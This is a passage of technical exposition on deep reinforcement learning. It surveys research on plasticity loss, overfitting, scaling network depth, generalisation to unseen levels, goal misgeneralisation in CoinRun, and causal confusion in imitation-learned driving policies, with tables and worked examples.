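With layer normalisation and residual connections, the encoder kept improving with size under ordinary training. The critic got worse as it grew, even with a good encoder and an advanced design. It did best when training repeatedly removed its smallest weights and added new connections where the gradient was strong. At any time, 60 per cent of possible connections were absent. The actor did best with a fixed random set of connections, because changing them during training made it unstable.

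All three networks trained on data that changed with the policy, but only the critic used bootstrapped targets. The critic had more difficulty than the other two, which suggests that bootstrapped targets do harm beyond the effect of changing data. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the three networks also learned different things. With all the changes combined, an agent with 362 million weights trained stably, whereas the original design failed completely at that size. Residual connections alone prevented the collapse, and sparse training brought a further gain. Ma and colleagues conclude that network design matters more than how connections change during training.

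### New experience in a growing store

A gradient can also weaken from one episode to the next, even in a network with only one layer. Many agents keep past experience in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. If the buffer holds k episodes, the newest makes up 1/k of the data. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity*, consider a network that has just minimised its error on the earlier episodes. At that point the old data and old targets contribute a gradient of zero, so

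new gradient = (1/k) × gradient from the new episode + effect of changed targets.

After 1,000 episodes, a surprising new episode has a thousandth of the influence it would have if it were the only one. Wu and colleagues argue that such weak gradients can leave training stuck at flat points where the error could still fall. The 1/k rule is exact only when the second term is zero, as it is for the last step of an episode, whose target includes no later prediction. The analysis also assumes that training fully minimises the error each time.

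The second mechanism in their theory is loss of rank in a matrix that compares the output gradients for every pair of training examples. If the matrix has full rank, small weight changes can adjust the output for any example without affecting the others. A sufficiently large network with random starting weights almost certainly has full rank, but one that starts with weights left over from earlier training may not. The theory explains how rank could be lost but does not prove that a given agent will lose it. Creus Castanyer and colleagues found a related symptom, low effective rank, in their deep agents, although they measured it within one layer.

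To counter the 1/k effect, Wu and colleagues sampled recent experience more often. They gave each experience a weight of 1 − age/T, where T is the age at which the weight would reach zero if they had not set a minimum. Average performance, excluding the best and worst quarters of the results, rose by 13.7 to 30.1 per cent. On a humanoid running task, the gain was largest when the agent made five updates per step. Favouring old experience gave weaker gradients and lower scores than equal sampling.

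These results support the remedy more firmly than the explanation, because recent samples might help even if they did not affect the gradient's strength. Recent samples resemble the situations the current policy reaches, and another theorem in the same work shows that performance depends on accuracy both there and in the situations the best policy would reach.

### Three failures with the same learning curve

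An agent's score may stop rising for several reasons. The network may have lost plasticity, meaning that it has become less able to fit new data during training. Optimisation may be poor, so that even a newly initialised network can't fit the data. Or the network may be overfitting, which means it fits its stored experience but predicts badly on other experience from the same environment.

| Fault | Training error | What happens with a newly initialised network |
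|---|---|---|
| Poor optimisation | High from the start | Fails too |
| Loss of plasticity | High on new data | Learns the new data |
| Overfitting to stored experience | Low, but high on held-out experience | Helps if it trains less on the old data or has better data |

In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) studied agents that overfit to early experience and then fail to learn from later experience. They called this primacy bias. In an extreme test, an agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot collected 100 data points and made 100,000 updates on them. It then trained normally on almost a million new data points but never recovered.

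In a less artificial test, an agent that made nine updates per step performed poorly. Nikishin and colleagues then gave all the experience it had collected to a newly initialised copy, which quickly approached the best possible score. The failed agent had evidently collected enough useful data but could no longer learn from it. Loss of plasticity would produce the same result, so the experiment does not establish that overfitting was the root cause.

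The remedy was to reinitialise some or all layers at intervals while keeping the replay buffer. With SAC, a standard method, this raised the average score on simulated-robot tasks from 501 to 656, again leaving out the best and worst quarters of scores. On Atari games, resetting only the last layer of another agent raised the score from 0.38 to 0.48. Resets worked in cases where weight penalties and dropout did not. Emptying the buffer as well was very harmful, because the new layers then had little to learn from.

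Li, Kumar and colleagues (2023) tested for overfitting more directly in *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting*. They measured the error on transitions held back from training. A transition is one step of experience, made up of a situation, an action, a reward and the next situation. Their main example was a simulated fish learning to swim, and they compared agents that made 1, 3, 9 or 20 updates per step.

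More updates made the agents worse. Li and colleagues tested whether poor exploration was responsible by training the agents on a successful agent's recorded experience, adding it gradually as if the agents were collecting it themselves. The problem remained, even when they shuffled the recordings first so that early and late data came from the same distribution. The bootstrapped targets still changed, though.

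As the number of updates rose, training error generally fell while error on held-out transitions rose, the usual sign of overfitting. The exception was the agent with 20 updates per step, whose training error did not fall, so it may also have had trouble optimising.

The held-out error was also useful for choosing among the four agents. For the swimming fish, the agent with the lowest held-out error had an average rank of 1.36, where 1 is best. Choosing by other measures gave average ranks of 2.2 to 2.4. Across seven tasks, though, the advantage was small, at 1.61 against 1.70 to 1.82. Li and colleagues warn that the apparent overfitting may coexist with other causes or result from them, such as overestimating the value of actions missing from the data.

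Later research has mostly looked for causes other than early overfitting. According to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), researchers have turned to measurable mechanisms such as dead units, growing weights and falling rank. Ma and colleagues used resets to test for plasticity loss. Resets greatly improved large dense networks but did not improve large sparse ones, which suggests that the sparse networks had not lost plasticity.

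If resetting a network's weights improves its performance, the improvement doesn't show which fault the reset fixed. In *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* (2024), Nauman and colleagues compared remedies for all three problems and found that resetting every weight also changed the measures of overestimation and overfitting, often more than remedies designed for those problems did. To separate the faults, a researcher would need to measure training error, held-out error and the performance of a newly initialised network on the same data.

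Li and colleagues' held-out transitions came from the task the agents were learning, so they don't test performance in a new environment.

### When extra depth pays

SimBa and the earlier BRO both use residual blocks, and both show that deep RL agents can benefit from larger networks. SimBa scaled successfully past 10 million weights, while BRO combined a larger critic with strong regularisation and a policy that favours exploration. However, most of the added size was width. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) note in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* that both designs used only about four layers because adding more brought little benefit.

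Wang and colleagues themselves trained networks of up to 1,024 layers. Their agents received a goal, such as a position in a maze, but no demonstrations and no rewards during training. The critic learned by a matching exercise. For each situation and action, it had to pick out a situation that really came later in the same run from a set that also included situations from other runs. Its error was

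−log(probability given to the true later situation).

The targets in this exercise came from the recording, so they were not bootstrapped from the network's own predictions. The actor then learned to choose actions that the critic scored highly for the requested goal. Every block of four layers had a residual connection, and every layer had layer normalisation. The agents also trained in fast simulators, which supplied plenty of new experience.

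Going from 4 to 64 layers increased the share of a run that the agent spent near its goal two- to fivefold on tasks with a robot arm, more than 20-fold in some long mazes and more than 50-fold on some humanoid tasks. The gains often came in jumps. With 4 layers the humanoid fell or threw itself towards the goal, and with 16 it walked upright. In three tasks, doubling the depth to 8 layers worked better than widening a 4-layer network from 256 units per layer to 2,048. Agents with deeper networks also reached some goals farther away than any in training.

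In one humanoid maze, performance was still improving at 1,024 layers, but only the critic was that deep. The researchers limited the actor to 512 layers because its error exploded at the start of training when it had 1,024. Residual connections and normalisation evidently did not remove every problem with the training signal.

A deeper agent might do better because it explores more widely or because it can represent more. To separate these effects, Wang and colleagues had one agent collect experience while a deep and a shallow network both learned from it. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collecting agent was deep, but both did badly when it was shallow. The extra layers therefore helped only when the data covered enough of the environment.

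The same group found that using more than 4 layers did not improve several methods with bootstrapped targets, and sometimes made them perform worse. Extra depth also helped little when the matching exercise used a fixed set of recordings. The table compares these results with those of Creus Castanyer and colleagues.

| Training task | Targets | Inputs | Effect of more layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, true labels | Fixed | Fixed | Still fits the data |
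| Classifier, reshuffled labels | Changed at intervals | Fixed | Fails to recover |
| PQN, original design | Bootstrapped | Change with the policy | Collapses |
| PQN, direct connections and Kron | Bootstrapped | Change with the policy | Keeps learning |
| Matching exercise, live simulation | Recorded | Change with the policy | Large gains |
| Matching exercise, fixed recordings | Recorded | Fixed | Little or no gain |

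Bootstrapped targets make depth harder to use, but not impossible, as the modified PQN agents show. Recorded targets alone don't make depth useful either, since the extra layers brought little benefit on fixed recordings. The studies used different tasks and networks, so we can't tell from comparing them how large each effect is.

### Tracing an action back to its cause

Stacked layers also make it hard to tell why a trained network chose an action. A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most affect an output. The simplest kind extends the chain of factors back to the pixels and shows how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the braking output.

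That slope can be misleading. Suppose b is the strength of a billboard's signal, c is the strength of a crossing car's, and a small network computes

braking = 1 − max(1 − b − c, 0).

When both signals are 1, braking is 1 and its slope with respect to each signal is zero, so the map is blank. Braking stays at 1 if only the car or only the billboard is removed, and drops to 0 only if both are. So the network may be using an object even if the map is blank there and removing that object alone doesn't change the braking.

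The slope can also change abruptly. The network that fitted three camera frames exactly, with output weights 5, −30 and 55, has a threshold at position 3. Its slope is −25 just below that position and +30 just above it. So two nearly identical images can produce opposite explanations for nearly identical steering angles. A deep ReLU network may have many such thresholds.

Even an accurate saliency map shows only which parts of the input affect the output. If the map highlights the billboard, the network might be braking for it or using its edge to locate the junction. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020) reviewed how RL researchers used saliency maps and found that many of their explanations were subjective or impossible to disprove. They tested such explanations by changing elements of Atari games and observing the effects. They concluded that saliency maps are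 useful for suggesting hypotheses but not for establishing them.

Measuring a network's outputs over a wide range of inputs can reveal more than measuring the slope at one point. Wang and colleagues plotted their critic's estimates across a maze in which the agent first had to move away from the goal. The 4-layer critic gave high values to places close to the goal in a straight line, even with a wall in between, while the 64-layer critic's values followed the route through the maze. The plot showed that the smaller network relied on straight-line distance, but it could not reveal reliance on anything else because only the agent's position varied.

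## Reinforcement-learning agents tested on levels they never trained on

A deep RL agent that has memorised a game can score as well as one that has learned to play it if researchers test them in the same game they trained on. Researchers normally tested agents this way until about 2018, so early results could not reveal overfitting. Zhao and colleagues suggest that deep RL was so hard to get working in training that few researchers went on to test for anything more.

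### Playing without looking at the screen

In the standard Atari simulator, the same button presses from the same start always produced the same game. An algorithm called Brute exploited this by searching for a high-scoring sequence of presses without using the screen. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) recount in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that in 2015 Brute beat the best learning method on 45 of 55 Atari games.

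Researchers responded by adding randomness to the test. With "sticky actions", the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of the new one. With random starts, each game begins from a different position. Brute fails both tests, because a fixed sequence of presses stops working as soon as anything changes. Hardly anyone had checked whether these tests would also reveal overfitting in a neural network.

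Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues checked this with computer-generated mazes, in which an agent had to collect certain objects and avoid others. They used separate mazes for training and testing, and the highest possible reward in each maze was 2.1. In a second version, they randomly made the reward for each object in the training mazes positive or negative and kept it fixed for that maze, so the same kind of object could be good in one maze and bad in another. An agent could do well only by memorising which objects were good in each maze, just as an image classifier has to memorise random labels.

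| Training mazes | Ordinary rewards: training / test | Random signs: training / test |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 / −0.1 | 2.1 / −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 / 1.2 | 2.1 / −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 / 2.0 | 2.0 / −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 / 2.1 | 1.2 / −0.1 |

These figures are for the simplest mazes and convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. With ordinary rewards, every agent had a perfect training score, though performance in new mazes ranged from useless to perfect. The results with random reward signs show that the networks could memorise about 1,000 mazes almost completely.

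A larger convolutional network memorised more, scoring 1.6 on the 10,000 mazes with random signs. After training on 100 or more mazes with ordinary rewards, it did at least as well as the smaller one in new mazes, so its extra capacity for memorising did no harm there. Fully connected networks, which lack shared filters, did worse, with a test score of 1.6 after training on 1,000 ordinary mazes. Shared filters suit this task because an object's ordinary reward doesn't depend on where it is in the maze.

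Overfitted agents still scored well on their training mazes under sticky actions, random starts or both, so these tests did not reveal the overfitting. A sticky action repeats the agent's previous action, which moves it only slightly, and a network that has memorised the maze can still act correctly from the next square. Random starts during training raised test scores a little, but the agents could still fit the random signs almost perfectly. Added randomness can therefore detect an agent that has memorised a sequence of actions, but not one that has memorised a level.

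### Small changes to a familiar game

Witty and colleagues looked for overfitting without generating new levels. They rebuilt the Atari game Amidar, in which a player moves around a grid, earns a reward for each line segment it crosses for the first time, and must avoid five enemies. Their version let them put a trained agent in situations that obeyed the rules but could never arise from the game's usual starting point.

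In one example, the researchers marked one segment as already crossed. The agent was now closer to finishing the level, yet its reward fell to about a tenth. When they marked up to four segments or moved the player's starting position, the agent mostly stood still, and it often lost without crossing any segments. Neither of these changes made the game too hard to learn. An agent trained with moved starting positions earned 90 per cent of the normal reward, and one trained with marked segments earned 77 per cent. An agent trained with enemies removed earned only 14 per cent, so that change failed the same check.

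The network also overestimated its future reward in the unfamiliar situations, though its estimates were roughly right in the normal game. Starting each training game with 50 random actions helped most, almost doubling the reward in the altered games. Halving the size of the fully connected layers also helped. Training until the score stopped rising made the agent slightly worse at handling changes.

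### How much variety does a task need?

*A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ballas and Pineau, 2018) shows that the number of training environments needed depends heavily on the task. In its simulated control tasks, a random seed set the starting conditions, and each agent was tested on 100 new seeds. About ten training seeds were enough for swinging up a two-part pendulum, and five for a robot arm throwing a ball into a box. When the throwing task had five boxes and the agent was given a number identifying the right one, agents overfitted even with 100 training seeds.

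Overfitting also depended on the form of the input. Agents learning to balance a pole overfit when they received images of it, but not when they received four numbers describing its position and motion.

To approximate real camera input, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau covered up photographs and handwritten digits and had an agent uncover them piece by piece until it could name the object or digit. A generalisation gap remained even with 10,000 training images, and it was wider than the gap for an agent that received the whole image. The agent could see each image in many partly covered versions, so it had more to overfit to. They conclude that ordinary simulators make generalisation look easy because they contain little noise and few misleading patterns.

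### CoinRun and ProcGen

For a larger test, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) built a platform game called CoinRun for *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. A character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin at the right end. A program generates as many levels as the experimenter wants. The table shows the percentage of levels solved by a network with three convolutional layers and by a deeper one with residual connections, averaged over five runs.

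| Training levels | Three layers: training / test | Deeper network: training / test |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% / 66.8% | 99.4% / 66.6% |
| 500 | 97.9% / 70.5% | 99.2% / 80.3% |
| 4,000 | 90.2% / 78.4% | 97.7% / 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 89.2% / 87.6% | 98.0% / 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 90.9% / 90.0% | 98.1% / 98.3% |

The deeper network's gap shrank from 33 points with 100 training levels to less than one point with 16,000. The two networks did equally well on new levels after training on 100 levels, so the deeper one was better only when the training set had enough variety. An even larger network improved on the deeper one, with diminishing returns.

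The number of training levels needed to close the gap between performance on training levels and on new ones varies from game to game. In a game of random mazes where the agent saw only the squares around it, an agent trained on 16,000 levels solved 99.2 per cent of them but 87.5 per cent of new ones. The gap closed at 128,000 training levels.

Cobbe and colleagues also tried the standard remedies for overfitting, training the deeper network on 500 CoinRun levels. A penalty on large weights (L2 regularisation) narrowed the gap noticeably, and dropout narrowed it less. Batch normalisation and data augmentation, which covered random parts of the image with coloured rectangles, also improved scores on new levels. Combining the weight penalty, augmentation and batch normalisation worked only slightly better than the best of them alone, perhaps because they all address the same weakness.

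Randomness in the agent's actions during training helped more than any of these. The researchers either replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones or gave it an extra reward for varying them. This is consistent with the maze experiments, where random starts also raised test scores a little. Randomness can improve an agent's performance on new levels without revealing whether the agent has memorised the old ones.

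The weight penalty helped the CoinRun agents, which already solved 99 per cent of their training levels and were held back by overfitting. In Creus Castanyer and colleagues' experiments, such penalties left large Atari agents at about the level of random play, but those agents had failed to learn even their training games, so their problem was not overfitting.

A single game is weak evidence, so Cobbe and some of the same colleagues built 16 games for the ProcGen benchmark, introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019). Agents overfitted small sets of training levels in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their scores on training levels and on new ones. Wider networks learned faster and did better on new levels, while a small network of the kind often used for Atari games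 hardly learned at all.

In many of the games, once the training set was large enough, adding levels raised the training score as well. In supervised learning, training performance usually falls as the training set grows, because a larger set is harder to fit. The researchers attribute the difference to easy levels in the larger sets, which teach the agent skills that help it with harder ones.

In another experiment, the researchers presented the levels in a fixed order, as an ordinary video game does, with each attempt starting at the first level and ending when the agent failed. In most of the games, agents learned to play the first several levels competently and seemed to be making good progress. When the researchers put the levels in random order, almost nothing the agents had learned carried over. A high score in other games with a fixed order of levels, such as many Atari games, may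 be just as uninformative.

These scores are from agents built in 2018 and 2019, and better methods followed. Keshari's results for the game heist show that the gap still existed in 2026, but his experiments were small and don't indicate how well the strongest current methods generalise.

### When the background identifies the level

An agent can memorise a level by recognising it from details that have nothing to do with playing it. Song, Jiang and colleagues call this observational overfitting in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They found an example in Sonic the Hedgehog, using an agent trained on 47 levels and rewarded for moving to the right. Saliency maps highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner of the screen. If a level always plays out the same way, the agent can use the timer to work out how far the character has got and which button to press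 next.

Saliency maps can only suggest such an explanation, so the researchers tested it. They trained agents on images of the scoreboard alone, and those agents reached the same training score as agents that saw the whole screen. Then they covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle and trained agents on the rest. The average reward on 11 new levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one type of network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. Separate runs varied by about 40, so the improvement is probably real, but at about 10 per cent it is too small for the scoreboard to have been the main obstacle to playing new levels. Clouds and background textures, which also move as the character advances, showed up in the saliency maps too.

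A small example shows how training on more levels can remove such a cue. Suppose a car is x metres to the right of its lane's centre and should steer by −x. The camera supplies a lane signal, always equal to x, and a background signal, which equals x in one town and −x in another. A linear policy computes

steering = −(a × lane signal + b × background signal).

Any weights with a + b = 1 steer the car perfectly in the first town. The lowest-norm choice is a = b = 0.5, but with those weights the two terms cancel in the second town, so the car never corrects its position. Steering perfectly in both towns requires a + b = 1 and a − b = 1, so training in both leaves only a = 1 and b = 0.

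Song and colleagues studied a higher-dimensional version with 100 useful inputs and 1,000 irrelevant ones that changed from level to level. The generalisation gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant inputs. Adding linear layers shrank the gap, even though they don't let a policy compute anything new, so they must have changed which perfectly fitting policy training produced.

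They then removed the useful part of the input to measure how many levels each of three networks could memorise from the background alone. The network with about 600,000 weights memorised 30 levels but not 50. One with 622,000 weights and residual connections memorised two but not five. The largest, with 823,000 weights and more residual connections, couldn't memorise even two. The ranking reverses for generalisation on CoinRun, where the largest network does best and the smallest does worst.

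The result differs from the maze experiments, in which a larger convolutional network memorised more. Residual connections may steer training away from memorising, as Song and colleagues suggest, or may just make this unusual task harder to learn. The number of weights was a poor guide to how much these networks memorised. Networks that classify photographs well also did not reliably play new levels of CoinRun well. The researchers trained a range of networks, most of them well-known image classifiers, on 100 levels of the game. All scored about 9 or 10 out of 10 in training, but their test scores ranged from 2.5 to 6.5.

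### Value estimates that depend on the level

Many agents, including those trained with PPO, learn both to choose actions and to estimate the return, often using the same layers. Raileanu and Fergus (2021) argue in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that this sharing causes overfitting, because estimating the return accurately can require details of the level that the policy doesn't need.

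Their example is two levels of the ProcGen game Ninja. Both begin with much the same scene, against a black background in one and a blue background in the other, and in both the right move is to go right. A typical agent finishes the black level in 24 steps and the blue one in 50. The only reward is 10 points at the end. If γ is 0.99, the return from the start is

black level: 10 × 0.99²⁴ = 7.9

blue level: 10 × 0.99⁵⁰ = 6.1.

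The opening scene doesn't show how long the level is, so the network can predict each level's return only by recognising the level, for instance from its background colour. An agent trained on 200 levels did estimate a higher return for the level with the black background. If the policy uses the same layers, it also receives features that identify the background, and its actions may come to depend on them.

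A policy network trained separately on the reward alone learns badly even on its training levels, because the reward is a weak and noisy training signal. Raileanu and Fergus therefore trained the policy network to predict the advantage as well, which is how much better or worse an action is than following the current policy. If waiting for one step changes nothing else, it lowers the return by 1 per cent, or about 0.08 in the black level and 0.06 in the blue one. The values the network must predict now differ between the levels by about 0.02 instead of 1.8, so recognising the levels helps much less. A separate network still estimates the return, but the policy no longer uses its features.

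Their full method, IDAAC, also trains a second network to predict, from the policy network's internal features alone, which of two screens from the same playthrough came first. The policy network is trained to make this prediction impossible, which removes information about how much of the level remains. Raileanu and Fergus report that, after training on 200 levels per game, IDAAC generalised better on ProcGen than any earlier method. It also beat popular methods on simulated-robot tasks with distracting backgrounds.

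### Running past the coin

A CoinRun agent can solve 98 per cent of new levels without learning to go for the coin. The coin is always at the right end of the level, so an agent that keeps moving right and avoids the obstacles will reach it.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels of the game CoinRun with the coin always at the end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the monsters and crossed the gaps, but they generally ran past the coin and carried on to the end. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. An agent keeps its skills in new conditions but earns little reward, because it acts as if it were maximising something other than the reward it trained on.

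Under their formal definition, an agent misgeneralises its goal if its reward is low and its actions are more probable for a system that maximises some reward than for an arbitrary policy. These probabilities are hard to compute outside a very small grid world, so for the larger games they instead showed that a plausible substitute goal fitted the behaviour. Further experiments supported "move right" over another candidate goal, "move to the wall".

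The number of coins collected can be misleading, because an agent that isn't looking for the coin will still often run into it. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment and found that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the altered levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. This small advantage may come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava better. In one level the trained agent reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping there, with the coin behind it.

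Langosco and colleagues found other substitutes for the intended goal:

| Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese always in the top right corner of a maze | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Reward for reaching a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Went to the gem 89 per cent of the time |
| Reward for opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests |

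The yellow gem is a doubtful case of failure, because training did not determine whether colour or shape mattered. The keys are a clearer case. The agent needs a key to open a chest, so picking up every key made sense while keys were scarce. Once there were more keys than chests, collecting the extra ones only delayed the reward.

These agents do well on new levels from the same generator, where an agent that had memorised its training levels would do badly. They fail only when the cue no longer coincides with the reward. They have learned a shortcut, in the sense used for the billboard. Training on more levels of the same kind would not help, because the coin would be at the right end of every one. Langosco and colleagues even argue that this failure requires varied training levels, because without them the agent wouldn't have learned skills that carry over to new levels.

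Varying a small share of the training levels can help a great deal. When only 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents became much more likely to go for the coin. In a separate replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere. The maze agents needed more variation, and kept heading for the corner until the cheese appeared across quite a large area in training. Sagawa and colleagues found that a large classifier may memorise the few exceptions and keep the shortcut. Memorising exceptions is harder when a program can generate new ones indefinitely, which may be why so few were enough in CoinRun.

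Langosco and colleagues knew which cue to break because they had set up the experiment. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies how to reduce the failure through the choice of training levels. Regret is the gap between the best possible return and the agent's return, and a minimax approach tries to minimise the largest regret. In the study's version of the key game, most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests hardly distinguish an agent that pursues keys for their own sake from one that pursues only chests. On most levels with 10 keys and 3 chests, the first agent has higher regret because it makes long detours for keys it can't use. A training method that selects high-regret levels should therefore pick these even if they are rare and nobody has identified the misleading cue, provided the level generator can produce them.

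## What driving policies do when an input is added or removed

Giving an imitating policy more information can make it drive worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a hypothetical car whose dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. One network trains on images of the road and the dashboard, and another trains on the same images with the dashboard covered. The first can reach a low training error by braking whenever the light is on. When it drives, it fails to brake for a pedestrian, because the light comes on only after the car has started braking. The second has to use the pedestrian as its cue to brake, and it drives well.

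The first network's reliance on the brake light is harder to detect than reliance on the billboard. A company could test that network on recordings from a town without billboards and find nothing wrong, because the light comes on when a human driver brakes in any town. The correlation between the light and braking breaks only when the network controls the pedals.

### Why the light predicts braking

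De Haan and colleagues draw the problem as a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. An arrow runs from the pedestrian to the driver's action, but none runs from the brake light to the action. Arrows also run from the previous situation and the previous action to all the current inputs. The brake light therefore predicts the driver's action without causing it. If the driver was braking for a pedestrian a tenth of a second ago, the light is on now, and the driver is probably still braking because the pedestrian is probably still there.

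The difference shows up in two probabilities:

P(driver brakes | light on) and P(driver brakes | do(light on)).

The first probability is the share of recorded frames with the light on in which the driver brakes, which is close to 1. The second is the probability that the driver would brake if someone switched the light on regardless of what was happening, which is no higher than usual. The "do" marks an intervention, a change made from outside. Training on recordings teaches a policy the first probability, but once the policy drives, its own mistakes change the inputs much as interventions would. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a model can predict the expert's response to interventions only if it has identified which inputs cause the expert's actions.

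### Adding the previous action

To test whether such an input does harm in practice, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the inputs of five tasks. These were driving a car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing three Atari games, where a small number on the screen indicated the previous action. Comparison networks had the same design and trained on the same demonstrations, but received random numbers instead of the previous action or, in the Atari games, the ordinary screen.

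All the networks predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. But when they were in control, those that received the previous action as an input needed many more demonstrations than the comparison networks to reach the same reward, or never reached it. In Pong, the networks that received the previous action predicted the expert's actions better than the comparison networks but played worse.

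The researchers planted the misleading input in these tasks. For driving, they reproduce results from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, a 2019 study by Dequan Wang and colleagues that trained two networks of the same design in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Both networks received an overhead view of the scene, and one also received the car's past positions. Perplexity measures how badly a network predicts held-out expert actions, so lower is better.

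| Measure | With motion history | Without motion history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out recordings | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

With the history, the network predicted the expert better but drove 46 per cent less distance and needed more than twice as many interventions. The collision figures vary too much to be convincing on their own. Ordinary overfitting to the recordings is unlikely to explain the worse driving, because it would have raised the error on held-out recordings. A lack of recovery examples can't be the whole explanation, since both networks trained on drives in which the researchers had deliberately disturbed the expert. The results fit causal confusion well, but they don't show which part of the history the network relied on.

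### Finding the causes by trial

De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to test different sets of inputs and keep the set that works best. They first train a single network, hiding a random selection of inputs at each step and indicating to the network which inputs are hidden, so that it can act as a different policy for each selection. Then they run it with various selections and record the return from each run.

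With 30 inputs there are more than a billion selections, far too many to try. The method therefore fits a formula with one weight per input, which estimates how much each input raises or lowers the return. Suppose a car has only two inputs, the pedestrian and the brake light, and the runs give these returns:

| Inputs available | Return |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian and light | 20 |
| Pedestrian only | 90 |
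| Light only | 10 |
| Neither | 10 |

The average return is 55 with the pedestrian as an input and 10 without it, so the pedestrian's weight is +45. The average is 15 with the light and 50 without it, so the light's weight is −35. The method therefore keeps the pedestrian and drops the light. Selecting inputs by error on recordings would have favoured keeping both.

Closed-loop performance improved in all five tasks. On the hill and hopping-robot tasks, the reward came close to that of the comparison networks after tens of runs, and on two of the three Atari games it matched theirs. A second version of the method queries the expert about the situations where the policies disagree most. It needed far fewer queries than DAgger on the two simpler tasks, but did not work on the Atari games.

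None of the five tasks involved traffic, and the method would be hard to apply to camera images. It requires each input to represent a separate thing, but a pixel may show a pedestrian in one frame and the dashboard in the next. For the games, the researchers trained another network to compress the screen into 30 or 50 numbers that were as separate as possible. When they mixed the inputs of the hill-climbing task, the return fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert answers. A company would also have to do the trial runs in a simulator, because some selections of inputs would leave out pedestrians.

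### Copying the last action

A policy can often infer the driver's previous action from two consecutive camera frames, even without a brake light. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, argue that this explains many reported cases of causal confusion. They expect a policy to copy the previous action when the expert's actions change slowly and the previous action can be inferred from recent inputs.

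Suppose a car waits at a red light for 30 seconds and then drives for 30 seconds, recorded at ten frames a second. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action is wrong in only one of the 600 frames. A policy that responds to the traffic light but misjudges it in 2 per cent of frames is wrong in 12. In closed loop, where the policy's actions control the car, the first policy never moves off because its previous action was always to brake.

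Wen and colleagues tested this on six simulated robots. The policies received the positions of the robot's joints in the last two frames but not their speeds. To detect whether policies were copying past actions, they trained a separate network to predict each action from the previous nine. On every robot, this network predicted the imitator's actions more accurately than the expert's. Its error on the imitator ranged from about a third of its error on the expert for a running robot to less than a thirtieth for a humanoid. One walking robot kept its right knee extended until it fell over, and some running robots never started to move.

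On five of the six robots, policies that received two frames still scored higher than policies that received one, because a single frame does not show how fast anything is moving. Even the two-frame policies scored well below the expert, so leaving out the history would not have solved the problem.

Wen and colleagues' remedy uses an adversary, a second network trained to predict the previous action from the policy's internal features, while the policy is trained to prevent this. But when a driver brakes for several seconds, the previous and current actions are the same, so removing all information about the previous action would also remove information about the current one. The adversary therefore receives the current action as an input, and the policy has to remove only the information about the previous action that the current one does not already provide. Wen and colleagues also limit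 how much information can pass through the features.

In closed loop, the full method earned more reward than ordinary imitation on all six robots. The walking robot's reward rose from 592 to 1,296, compared with 2,428 for the expert, while the humanoid's rose only from 565 to 671, compared with 4,963. For the hopping robot, using the adversary alone increased the error on held-out expert actions about tenfold but more than doubled the reward. DAgger did better still with 1,000 or more expert queries. Wen and colleagues did not test driving, and report that their gains with image inputs were not yet significant.

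### Cars that stay stopped

The car's current speed is only a single number, but adding it as an input can do the same harm as adding a history. In the red-light example, the speed is zero in about 300 frames, and the driver brakes in nearly all of them. A policy can fit those frames by braking whenever the speed is zero, but then it will never pull away from a stop.

Codevilla, Santana and colleagues call this the inertia problem in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. They trained policies in the CARLA simulator on recordings of a privileged planner, a simulated driver that receives true object positions instead of camera images. The policies received one camera image, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left". A test drive succeeded if the car reached its goal in time without a significant collision. The researchers attributed a failure to inertia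 if the car stood still without trying to accelerate for at least the last 8 seconds.

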